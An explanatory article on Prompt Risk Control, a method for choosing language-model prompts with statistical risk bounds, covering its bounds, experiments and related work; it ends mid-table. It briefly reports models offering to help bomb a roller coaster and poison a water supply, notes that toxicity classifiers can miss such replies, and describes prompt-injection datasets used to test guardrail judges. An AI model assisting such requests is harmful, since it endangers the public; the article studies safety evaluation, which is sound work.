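# Prompt Risk Control: statistical risk bounds for choosing language-model prompts

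## What the method guarantees

Prompt Risk Control (PRC) is a statistical procedure for choosing the prompt of a large language model. The prompt here is the instruction, worked examples, or both that a developer adds to every user query. Thomas Zollo, Todd Morrill, Zhun Deng, Jake Snell, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, all at Columbia or Princeton, introduced the procedure in *Prompt Risk Control*, a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

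Developers mostly choose prompts by running several on a sample of queries and keeping the one with the best average score. But a prompt whose replies are the most helpful on average may still give some users very toxic ones. The prompt may also do worse on later queries if the sample was a lucky one. PRC lets the developer replace the average with another measure of how bad the responses are. It then gives an upper bound on that measure that very probably holds for the whole population of queries, rather than just the measure's value on the sample.

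### Loss and risk

A loss is a score between 0 and 1 for a single response, where lower is better. It can be the output of a toxicity classifier, or one minus a ROUGE score, which measures the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. A risk is a single number, such as the mean, that summarises the distribution of losses over the population of queries.

Several other risks are defined using the quantile function Q(β), the smallest loss that at least a fraction β of responses do not exceed. The value at risk (VaR) is Q(β) at one chosen β. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of responses. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the losses are across the population, and it is 0 when all losses are equal.

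In a hypothetical case, prompt A has a loss of 0.02 on nine queries in ten and 0.82 on the tenth, while prompt B has a loss of 0.12 on every query. Prompt A has the lower average loss, at 0.10, but its highest loss is much larger than prompt B's.

| Risk | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean loss | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| VaR, β = 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0 |

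Prompt A has the lower mean loss. It also has the lower VaR, by a wider margin, because its bad tenth lies entirely beyond the 0.9 quantile. Prompt B has the lower CVaR and Gini coefficient, although a prompt with a loss of 0.9 on every query would also have a Gini coefficient of 0. PRC works with any of these measures, and the developer has to decide which one fits the harm in question.

### From candidates to a returned set

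The developer starts with a fixed list of candidate prompts. Zollo and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants a helpful, non-toxic chatbot and creates 25 candidates by pairing each of 5 system instructions with each of 5 sample exchanges.

The validation set consists of n queries from the population that the chatbot will serve. The model answers every query under each of the 25 candidates, and the loss function scores the answers, giving n losses per candidate. From these losses PRC computes an upper bound on each candidate's risk, using a formula that depends on the kind of risk. It returns the candidates whose bound is below the risk limit α, the highest risk the developer will accept. In the illustration, the risk is the VaR of toxicity at β = 0.925 and α is 0.05, so a candidate passes if the data support the claim that at least 92.5% of its replies score 0.05 or less. PRC uses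 only the model's outputs, so it also works on a proprietary model behind an API.

A bound that rests on a sample can fail. The failure probability δ is the chance of failure that the developer will tolerate, 0.05 in the illustration. The returned set P̂ is an (α, δ)-risk-controlling prompt set if

P( R(G_p, l) ≤ α for all p in P̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where G_p is the model with prompt p, l is the loss and R is the risk.

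The randomness comes from which n queries are drawn for the validation set, since the true risks of the 25 prompts and α are fixed. If a thousand organisations each drew their own validation set from the same population and ran PRC on the same candidates, about 950 or more of them should get a set with no bad prompts. The others would have drawn unrepresentative queries and could not tell this from their data.

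The guarantee "for all p" requires every prompt's bound to hold at once. If each of 25 bounds could fail 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure might be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing δ by the number of tests. With δ = 0.05, each bound may then fail with probability at most 0.002, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 25 × 0.002 = 0.05, however correlated the prompts' scores are.

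PRC may also return an empty set, which satisfies the definition trivially. If all 25 candidates are too toxic, PRC returns an empty set at least 95% of the time, but any prompt it does return is certainly too toxic. So 1 − δ is the success rate of the procedure over many validation sets, not the probability that a particular returned prompt is safe. Zollo and colleagues suggest that a developer with an empty set may need to improve the model. A developer who instead studies the losses and writes new prompts should test them on new queries, since the guarantee requires a list that nobody adjusted to the validation data.

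### Picking the most helpful prompt

If the method returns several prompts, the developer can choose the one with the lowest bound. Zollo and colleagues also propose a second stage, in which the developer scores the returned prompts for some other quality, such as helpfulness, on the same validation data and deploys the best. The risk guarantee still holds, although reusing data in this way usually causes problems.

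With probability at least 1 − δ, all 25 bounds hold at once. When they do, every prompt in the returned set has risk at most α, so the developer can pick any of them, by helpfulness score or at random, without breaking the guarantee. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result behind this step and notes that a user may optimise a second metric on the same data "without concern about double-dipping".

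The method gives no such guarantee for helpfulness. The chosen prompt's average helpfulness score tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy scores, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. If ten surviving prompts were equally helpful, one would still score highest by luck.

How much the winner's curse matters depends on the sample size and on how hard the developer searched. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the data used to select it, the winner scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part of that gap may reflect a real advantage, because the reference value gives weight to the whole shortlist and the winner may be better than the rest. In a cleaner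 comparison, they chose the winner on some of the questions and scored it on others, and the gap fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points. In their simulations, the overestimate grew with the number of candidates.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found much larger errors in a harsher setting, where a model repeatedly rewrote its own instruction and every rewrite was scored on the same questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. PRC makes a single pass over a fixed list of prompts, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide.

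A developer who wants an unbiased estimate of helpfulness can score the chosen prompt on fresh queries. Hu and Tang found that using 64 questions that had played no part in selection removed the average bias of the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The developer can also use PRC to bound unhelpfulness as a second loss, dividing δ over 50 tests instead of 25. This gives a conservative upper bound on unhelpfulness rather than an estimate.

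### Where the guarantee comes from

PRC belongs to a family of distribution-free methods, whose guarantees hold for any loss distribution as long as the data are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.). The family grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that misses the true one with probability at most α.

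Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, replaced the miss rate with the mean of any loss that never rises as the set grows. They took the two-number form of guarantee that PRC also uses, with risk at most α in at least 1 − δ of draws, from tolerance regions, a statistical tool of the 1940s. Their proof relies on the loss never rising with set size, which lets the developer adjust one parameter until the bound falls below α without correcting for having tried many settings.

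Prompts have no such parameter, since prompt 7 is not a larger version of prompt 6. Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, removes the need for one. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α, and it returns the settings for which the data reject that hypothesis after a correction such as Bonferroni's. The settings can therefore be of any kind and in any order.

Their worked examples mostly concern mean losses. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) covered VaR, CVaR and other quantile risks by bounding the entire loss distribution. The same five researchers then added measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient, and later wrote the PRC paper with Morrill. Most of the statistics in PRC therefore comes from earlier work. The 2024 paper applied it to prompts, which to its authors' knowledge nobody had tried, and extended it to changed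 queries.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) gives a related guarantee, but neither that guarantee nor PRC's implies the other. It bounds the expected loss on the next query, where the expectation also averages over draws of the calibration data (its name for the validation set). PRC's bound holds for at least 1 − δ of draws. For the mean loss with α = 0.05, an average guarantee permits a procedure whose risk is 0.01 after half of the draws and 0.09 after the other half. PRC with δ = 0.05 rules that out. But PRC allows a risk as high as 1 after 5% of draws, so its average over draws could reach 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, which is above α.

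When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested Conformal Risk Control, which bounds the average risk, on images of gut polyps with α = 0.1, the risk over 1,000 random splits of the data averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average meets the guarantee, but with that spread a good share of the single splits must have had a risk above 0.1, some of them because of noise in the test images. A developer who draws one validation set and deploys once will probably prefer PRC's high-probability guarantee. The average guarantee is more efficient, since its risk approaches α at a rate of 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the high-probability methods, and it has no δ to choose.

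The original Conformal Risk Control also needs a loss that never rises as the tuning parameter increases. Without one, the expected loss can exceed α by an arbitrary amount, so the method was unsuitable for choosing from a list of prompts. Two papers from 2026 relax this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the average guarantee to stable selection rules, for which adding or removing one data point barely changes the risk of the selected setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) studies a finite grid of m options, which is close to PRC's list of candidates, and shows that the excess over α is of order √(log(m)/n). The 1/n rate no longer holds in that setting, and the guarantee still concerns expected loss.

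### What the guarantee leaves out

PRC's guarantee applies to the population, so individual users cannot tell from it how good their own reply will be. A bound at a more extreme quantile would cover more people, but as Zollo and colleagues point out in the ICLR text, nobody would know which people those were.

A VaR limit also leaves the largest losses in the population unconstrained. With β = 0.925, up to 7.5% of replies may exceed the limit by any amount. If a chatbot sends a million replies, 75,000 of them could have a toxicity of 1.0 without violating the guarantee, and they could all go to people who ask about the same subject. Snell and colleagues describe this fraction as outliers that the VaR excludes, a term better suited to measurement errors than to replies that users receive. A CVaR limit partly constrains these losses. If the worst 7.5% of replies have an average loss of at most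 0.3, then at most 2.25% of all replies can have a loss of 1.

These guarantees apply only to the chosen loss function. If the toxicity classifier misses some kind of abuse, the guarantee still holds for the classifier's scores, even though users receive the abuse it missed.

The guarantee also requires the developer to draw the validation queries i.i.d. from the distribution of queries in deployment. PRC has an extension for covariate shift, where the mix of queries changes but the distribution of loss for any given query stays the same. The extension resamples the validation data by importance weight, which is the ratio of a query's probability in deployment to its probability in the validation data.

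The model must stay the same too, and a provider may update a model behind an API without telling anyone. Zollo and colleagues claim validity for such models only if they are "not unknowingly modified". The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, must also match. If the losses were measured at temperature 0, the guarantee does not cover a chatbot that runs at 0.8.

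## How the risk bounds are computed

PRC takes its bounds from Learn then Test for the mean loss, Quantile Risk Control for VaR and CVaR, and Statistical Dispersion Control for inequality. A loose upper bound on a prompt's risk is still valid, but it makes PRC reject prompts whose true risk meets the limit α.

### The mean loss

The simplest bound on the mean comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n i.i.d. losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample mean falls short of the true mean by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for x gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

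true mean ≤ sample mean + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 500 queries and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.055, so a prompt with an average loss of 0.05 on the sample has a bound of about 0.105, which exceeds a limit of 0.10. Halving the margin requires four times as many queries.

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every set of losses because it allows for the most scattered case, in which half the losses are 0 and half are 1. The variance in that case is 0.25, but if a prompt's true mean loss is 0.05, the variance is at most 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound of Bates and colleagues takes this into account by combining a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with a result by Bentkus. Under Bentkus's result, a low sample mean is at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as it would be if every loss were 0 or 1. The bound is the largest true mean for which the stricter of the two inequalities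 still allows a probability of at least δ that the sample mean is as low as the one observed.

If 25 of 500 replies fail and the rest are perfect, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is about 0.075 instead of 0.105, and the prompt passes. When losses can only be 0 or 1, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a slightly tighter bound of about 0.069, and Bates and colleagues recommend it for all such losses.

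The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound can be much too cautious for graded scores such as toxicity and ROUGE. It uses only the mean of the sampled losses, so it would still be 0.075 if all 500 replies had a loss of exactly 0.05. For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which works like a series of bets against a proposed value R of the true mean. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, which grows when a loss is below R and shrinks when a loss is above it. If R is the true mean, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so R is rejected if the capital gets that large. When the losses vary little, the bettor can bet more and reject wrong values sooner. Zollo and colleagues name only the Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds for the mean, but PRC works with any valid bound, and this one is probably the better choice for graded losses.

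The textbook method, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the sample mean, is less reliable. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, its bound fell below the true mean too often when that mean was small, unless the sample was large.

### The cost of testing many prompts

These bounds are equivalent to the hypothesis tests in *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Each prompt gets a p-value, which measures how surprising its low losses would be if its risk were above α. A p-value below δ corresponds to an upper risk bound below α. With the Bonferroni correction, the p-value threshold for each of N prompts is δ/N.

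With 500 queries and 20 prompts, each test may fail with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and Hoeffding's margin rises from 0.055 for a single prompt to 0.077. With 400 prompts it would be 0.095. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of prompts only through a logarithm.

Leaving out the correction does much more harm. If 20 unacceptable prompts each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In the main description of PRC's algorithm, the developer only computes a high-probability bound for each prompt and keeps the prompts whose bounds are below α. Zollo and colleagues call for the correction in their discussion of multiple losses and risks, and an appendix mentions a union bound over prompts, which is equivalent. A developer who follows only the main algorithm could easily compute all 20 bounds at δ = 0.05 and lose the joint guarantee.

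Bonferroni is often stricter than necessary, especially when the prompts' scores are strongly correlated. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative, fixed sequence testing. The developer ranks the prompts before looking at the validation data, which can be done with a separate pilot sample, then tests each one in order at the full δ and stops at the first that fails. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because a false pass requires the first bad prompt in the sequence to pass, which happens with probability at most δ. In their experiments, fixed sequence testing found acceptable settings much more often than Bonferroni did, but those settings were mostly thresholds with a natural order. With prompts, if a weak candidate near the top of the list fails, none of the candidates below it are tested.

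Prompt Risk Control also describes a more flexible scheme, in which a prompt's share of δ goes to the others once it passes. If 20 prompts start with 0.0025 each and one passes, the other 19 can each be tested at 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026. With equal sharing, this scheme never returns fewer prompts than Bonferroni.

### From one band to every tail measure

Quantile Risk Control, by Snell and colleagues, uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), the fraction of all responses with a loss of x or less. A lower bound on F gives an upper bound on the quantile function Q. For example, if the lower bound is 0.93 at a loss of 0.04, then at least 93% of responses have a loss of 0.04 or less, so Q(0.93) is at most 0.04.

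To build the curve, the developer sorts the n losses from smallest to largest. If the loss distribution is continuous, the value of F at the i-th smallest loss has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With tied losses, the bound still holds but is more cautious. The developer can therefore compute thresholds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ in advance such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, F is at least bᵢ at the i-th smallest loss for every i at once. The curve is flat between observed losses. Above the largest observed loss, it is drawn as if the remaining fraction 1 − bₙ of responses all had the worst possible loss, 1.

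The result is an upper bound B(β) on Q(β) at every β. Snell and colleagues consider risks of the form

R = ∫₀¹ Ψ(β) Q(β) dβ,

where the weights Ψ(β) are non-negative and integrate to 1. Replacing Q with B gives an upper bound on R.

| Risk | Weights Ψ(β) |
| --- | --- |
| Mean loss | 1 everywhere |
| VaR at β₀ | All weight at β₀ |
| CVaR at β₀ | 1/(1 − β₀) above β₀, 0 below |
| Average VaR from β₁ to β₂ | 1/(β₂ − β₁) between them, 0 elsewhere |

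These bounds all hold whenever the curve lies below F, so they need no further correction, and the developer can choose the measure after seeing the losses. Only a second loss function adds to the number of tests, because it has its own distribution and needs its own curve.

### Which band to use

The curve is one side of a confidence band, and there are several ways to set its thresholds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band subtracts the same margin from the observed fraction i/n at every point. For large n, this margin is almost exactly √(ln(1/δ)/2n), the same as Hoeffding's margin. With n = 3,500, δ = 0.05 and one prompt, it is about 0.021.

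This is tolerable for VaR but a serious problem for CVaR. At β = 0.925, the VaR bound is the 3,310th smallest of the 3,500 losses, whereas an exact calculation for that one quantile would give roughly the 3,264th. CVaR at the same β is the average of the worst 7.5% of losses. Even if every observed loss is 0, the band allows 2.1% of responses to have a loss of 1, so the CVaR bound is 0.021/0.075, or about 0.28. No prompt could pass a CVaR limit of 0.2 with this band.

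The Berk–Jones band has a margin that narrows towards both ends. Among 3,500 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest is almost certain to be very close to 1, while the middle one can be much further from 0.5. The Berk–Jones thresholds reflect this by giving every sorted loss the same individual chance of violating its threshold. In the all-zero example, even the cruder method of splitting δ equally over the 3,500 thresholds leaves only 0.3% of responses unaccounted for and gives a CVaR bound of about 0.042, and the Berk–Jones bound is at least as tight. No distribution-free method could go below about 0.011, because a prompt with a true CVaR just under that value would still produce 3,500 zero-loss responses more than 5% of the time.

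Snell and colleagues also introduced a truncated Berk–Jones band, which leaves out the low quantiles and uses all of δ for the range of interest. They compared the bands on MS-COCO, an image-recognition dataset, using each to choose a threshold for a classifier. The table gives the average guarantee over 1,000 trials.

| Bound | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.142 | 0.287 | 0.971 |
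| Berk–Jones | 0.088 | 0.179 | 0.453 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | – | – | 0.419 |
| Waudby-Smith–Ramdas (mean only) | 0.055 | – | – |
| Single sorted loss (one VaR only) | – | 0.166 | – |
| Test loss of the Berk–Jones choice | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.208 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov guarantee for CVaR is nearly worthless because it is close to 1, the maximum possible loss. Even the best CVaR guarantee in the table is about twice the test loss. For the mean and for a single VaR, the specialised bounds are tighter than the general bands, so they are the better choice for a developer who is sure to need only one of these measures.

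Truncation weakens the band outside its target range. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, report a case with 100 samples in which a band truncated for CVaR gave a bound of 0.50 on the mean, compared with 0.25 from the ordinary Berk–Jones band. They propose tuning the thresholds numerically to the chosen measure, using part of the data to choose the band's shape and the rest to compute the bound. In the same case, tuning lowered the mean bound to 0.23, but it only lowered the CVaR bound from 0.864 with truncation to 0.855, because better statistics cannot tighten a tail bound much with so few samples.

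Calculating the bounds takes little compute. The computation needed to find the Berk–Jones thresholds grows with n², but the thresholds depend only on n and the failure probability, so the developer computes them once and reuses them for every prompt. Zollo and colleagues report that the procedure runs on an ordinary personal computer. Generating the replies takes most of the compute, since 20 prompts and 3,500 queries require 70,000 replies.

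### Samples needed for rare failures

Some failures are so harmful that even one failure in a thousand replies is too many. For these, the loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the mean loss is the failure rate p.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives an upper bound of about ln(1/δ)/n when n is large. At δ = 0.05 the bound is roughly 3/n, so certifying a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies with no failures. With 20 prompts and the Bonferroni correction, it takes about 60,000 failure-free replies from each prompt, or 1.2 million in total. If one failure occurs, the requirement for a single prompt rises from 30,000 replies to about 47,000.

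The choice of bound greatly affects how many replies are needed. Hoeffding's simple formula would require about 150 million replies with no failures to certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for one prompt. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound gives the same answer as the exact calculation when there are no failures.

Bates and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that when α is 0.001, about 10,000 samples are enough to bring the bound within 10% of the true risk. This seems too optimistic for losses that are either 0 or 1. If the true failure rate is 0.001, a typical sample of 10,000 contains 10 failures. At δ = 0.1, the level in their simulations, the exact bound for that sample is about 0.0015, more than 50% above the true rate.

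A developer with 3,500 queries and 20 prompts, as in PRC's chatbot experiment, can certify a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 580. Choosing a smaller δ or adding prompts raises the bound relatively little, because the bound depends on both only through a logarithm. But certifying a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many failure-free replies.

### Inequality between users

The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between the losses of two randomly chosen responses, divided by twice the mean loss. Deng and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the quantile function:

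G = 2 ∫₀¹ β Q(β) dβ / ∫₀¹ Q(β) dβ − 1.

Q appears in both the numerator and the denominator of G, so the developer bounds G from above by using an upper bound on Q in the numerator and a lower bound on Q in the denominator. Deng and colleagues get the lower bound by applying the same thresholds to the losses in reverse order.

Prompt Risk Control states that both sides of the bound hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer need not split δ between them. However, the paper's proof only shows that each side holds separately with that probability, which guarantees both together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With a single observed loss from a continuous distribution, the joint probability is exactly 1 − 2δ. A developer who wants both sides to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ should therefore use δ/2 for each. With 20 prompts and δ = 0.05, this widens a Kolmogorov–Smirnov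 band by only about 6%.

A more serious difficulty is that the Gini coefficient can favour a worse prompt. Suppose half of prompt A's replies have a loss of 0.1 and half have 0.3, while half of prompt B's have 0.5 and half have 0.7. Every reply from B is worse than every reply from A. The average difference between two replies is 0.1 for both prompts, but B has the larger mean loss, so its Gini coefficient is lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.25 for A. The ranking also depends on whether one measures losses or scores. If the loss is one minus a quality score, A's scores are 0.9 and 0.7 and B's are 0.5 and 0.3. The Gini coefficients of the scores are 0.0625 for A and 0.125 for B, which reverses the ranking.

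The developer can prevent this by also setting a limit on the mean loss. The same band bounds both the Gini coefficient and the mean, so no further correction is needed. In the example, a mean limit of 0.3 would exclude B, whose mean is 0.6. The developer could instead minimise a weighted sum of the mean and the Gini coefficient. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues minimised a bound on the mean plus 0.2 times the Gini coefficient, which would also favour A. Separate limits seem safer, because a weight above 2.4 on the Gini coefficient would favour B again.

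The Gini coefficient also does not show who bears the losses. If the developer knows each user's group, PRC can bound the difference between groups directly. For example, if the median loss lies between 0.10 and 0.16 for one group and between 0.12 and 0.20 for another, the medians differ by at most 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Each group needs its own band, so the number of tests is the number of prompts times the number of groups.

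The width of each band depends on the size of the group. If a group makes up 10% of 500 queries, its band is computed from 50 losses. Even before any correction for multiple tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov upper bound on the group's median loss is the 68th percentile of its observed losses. Better bands can make the bounds much tighter. Deng and colleagues compared four groups of 100 online comments each, defined by the race and gender the comments mentioned, and bounded the largest difference between the groups' (slightly smoothed) median losses. The observed difference was below 0.001. A band with a constant margin gave a bound of 0.91, the Berk–Jones band gave 0.075, and their numerically tuned band gave 0.016.

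## Choosing among candidate prompts: experiments and later tests

Zollo and colleagues tested PRC on three tasks, using open models from 2022 and 2023. Current models are far stronger, so the error rates and toxicity scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiments still show how the bounds behave and how much the choice of prompt can matter.

### Code, chat and medical questions

The simplest experiment bounded the error rate of a single prompt. CodeLlama-7b, a programming model from Meta, wrote solutions to problems from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks. It had ten attempts at each problem, and the loss was 0 if at least one attempt passed all the unit tests and 1 otherwise. In each of 100 trials, Zollo and colleagues drew 500 problems at random, used them to compute bounds at δ = 0.05, and compared the bounds with the average loss on the remaining problems. The Hoeffding–Bentkus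 bound was tighter than Hoeffding's and stayed close to the held-out average, whether the prompt contained no worked examples or three. Because the loss allows ten attempts, the bound does not cover the error rate of a product that shows users only the first program.

Zollo and colleagues describe this use of PRC as free, since a developer who has benchmarked a prompt already has the data. That is true only if the developer chose the prompt before benchmarking it. If the developer chose it by comparing prompts on the same 500 problems, the bound has to cover every prompt compared. The paper's appendix lists 12 instructions for this task, and correcting for 12 candidates would widen Hoeffding's margin from 0.055 to 0.074.

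The chatbot experiment used the whole procedure. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11.3 billion parameters, answered queries from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset using 20 candidate prompts. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored the toxicity of each reply, and a separate reward model scored its helpfulness. A prompt passed if its Berk–Jones bound, computed from 3,500 validation queries with δ = 0.05, showed that at least 92.5% of replies had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less.

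The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit on held-out queries. PRC's choice, the most helpful of the prompts that passed, met it. The two prompts are very similar. Both call the model a helpful chatbot, but the first adds instructions to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, while the second adds instructions to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster so that everyone dies, the model suggested a bomb under the first prompt and refused under the second. A developer could hardly have guessed this from the wording, which is a good reason to test prompts. However, none of the 50 chatbot instructions in the appendix tells the model to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment does not show how PRC compares with writing a more careful prompt.

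In the third experiment, Falcon-40B Instruct summarised patients' questions from the MeQSum dataset so that a doctor could read them quickly. The loss was one minus ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Zollo and colleagues used 500 validation questions and set a limit of 0.33 on the Gini coefficient of the losses. The losses were more even for the best prompt within the limit than for the prompt with the best average ROUGE-L, but its summaries scored lower on average.

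Part of this trade-off may come from the Gini coefficient itself, which measures the average difference between losses relative to the mean loss. If two prompts have equally spread losses, the one with the lower mean loss has the higher Gini coefficient. A limit on the average difference alone would not favor either prompt.

The chatbot and medical results each come from a single validation sample, so they illustrate the method but cannot show that the guarantee holds in 95% of draws.

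### What the toxicity score misses

Detoxify gives each text separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. Zollo and colleagues used the highest of the six as the loss. Detoxify scores the reply without the query, so it can miss harm that depends on the query, whereas the reward model takes both as input.

In one example from the appendix, a user asks for the best way to poison a large water supply, and the model offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user wants. The paper gives no toxicity score for this reply, but the reply is polite and contains no insult or threat, so Detoxify may well have rated it as harmless. If so, it would count towards the 92.5% that meet the limit, and PRC could certify a prompt under which the model politely helps with every dangerous request.

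Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that PRC needs a loss function that measures quality accurately. They call evaluating generated text an open challenge and note that common metrics such as ROUGE fail to capture its quality. They expect better metrics to strengthen PRC's guarantees directly. A developer could also use human ratings as the loss, but in the chatbot experiment people would have had to rate all 70,000 replies.

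### Calibrating machine scores against human ratings

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to guarantee a limit on human ratings while using only machine scores in deployment. Their method filters one model's replies instead of choosing among prompts. Zhun Deng co-wrote both this paper and the PRC paper.

The model writes several replies to each calibration query, and both people and a machine scorer rate all of them. For any cut-off λ on the machine score, the developer keeps the replies that score below λ and records the worst human rating among them. Raising λ can only add replies, so the worst rating never improves. The method therefore has a single parameter to adjust, unlike a choice from a list of prompts. The developer raises λ as long as an upper bound on the CVaR of the worst ratings stays within α, and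 does not need to correct for the number of cut-offs. In deployment, the model generates replies until one scores below the chosen λ, or else declines to answer.

The guarantee holds even if the machine scores agree poorly with the human ones, but the cut-off then has to be lower and the model has to generate more replies before one passes.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 7B with 10,000 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The model wrote 40 continuations of each opening, of which at most 32 remained after filtering for quality and variety. The researchers used 60% of the openings for calibration and the rest for testing, with CVaR limits between 0.15 and 0.35 and 95% confidence. On the test data, CVaR stayed within the limit whether it was computed over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases. They also compared a bound based on the normal distribution with the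 more conservative bands from Quantile Risk Control. The normal bound came closest to the limit and needed the fewest continuations, with the largest advantage for the worst 10%.

In this test, the original Detoxify model stood in for the human raters, and versions of it that Chen and colleagues had retrained on skewed data served as the machine scorer. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78, and generating an acceptable reply took less computation as the correlation rose. Since Detoxify was again given only the replies, the test does not show whether the method would catch a politely worded reply that offers to help a poisoner. Human raters who also saw the query would probably catch it, but at the scale of this test they might have to rate up to 192,000 replies, compared with 70,000 in PRC's chatbot experiment.

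The paper's introduction describes its guarantees as finite-sample, but the theorem behind the normal bound holds only in the limit of very large samples. This probably matters little with 6,000 calibration queries, but with 200, the worst 10% is only 20 cases, so the Berk–Jones version would be safer.

### When no prompt passes

Zollo and colleagues also had LLaMA 2 7B summarise news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum datasets. The ROUGE-L scores were about 0.15 to 0.20, so the losses were about 0.80 to 0.85. The bounds, especially those on the tail, were too close to the maximum of 1 to be very informative. PRC would return an empty set if the risk limit were much lower than these bounds.

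Zollo and colleagues' advice to improve the model in such cases is sensible if the model is bad, but a low ROUGE-L score is weak evidence of that. The reference summaries in XSum are single sentences, and a good summary in different words may have little overlap with them. An empty set can also result from weak candidate prompts or too few validation queries. A developer can recognise a shortage of data by looking at the risk on the sample. More queries will probably help if some prompt's sample risk is well below α and only its bound is too high, but probably not if the sample risk is above α for every prompt.

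A developer who thinks the model is the problem can retrain it to behave better in the worst cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to improve its worst replies, with a setting for what share of replies counts as the worst. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the average toxicity of the worst fifth of replies was 0.46 before training. Adding an instruction that stated the desired risk level lowered it to 0.39, and training lowered it to about 0.11. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) similarly lets the developer specify improvements at chosen quantiles. Liu and colleagues caution that their results rely mainly on automatic scorers, which are imperfect proxies for human judgement. Their method also gives no bound for the population of queries, so a developer could still use PRC on the retrained model.

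### Guardrail prompts: a fixed pool or a search

The alternative is to find better prompts. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed pool of candidates with a search that writes new ones in response to test results. A guardrail blocks attacks on an AI system. In their study, it is a general-purpose model whose system prompt specifies what to block. The risk is the share of attacks that the guardrail misses, and the best prompt lets through the most benign requests while keeping this risk at or below α.

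The tests used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as judges and two datasets of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. BIPIA contains injections hidden in outside text, such as a document, and Deepset contains direct attempts by users. The two judges, two datasets and three limits on the missed-attack rate (0.10, 0.20 and 0.30) gave 12 settings, all with δ = 0.10.

The fixed-pool method, CPS, is close to PRC with a mean loss. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, writes 20 prompts using separate training data. CPS then computes an exact binomial bound for each prompt on the certification data, applies the Bonferroni correction, and picks the passing prompt that allows the most benign requests. The search method, CRISP, starts from one prompt and makes up to two rewrites in each of 20 rounds. One tries to stop a prompt that has passed from blocking benign requests,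 and the other tries to make a prompt that has failed catch more attacks.

The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of benign requests allowed on test data. A dash means that no prompt passed.

| Judge | Dataset | Limit α | Fixed pool (missed / allowed) | CRISP (missed / allowed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
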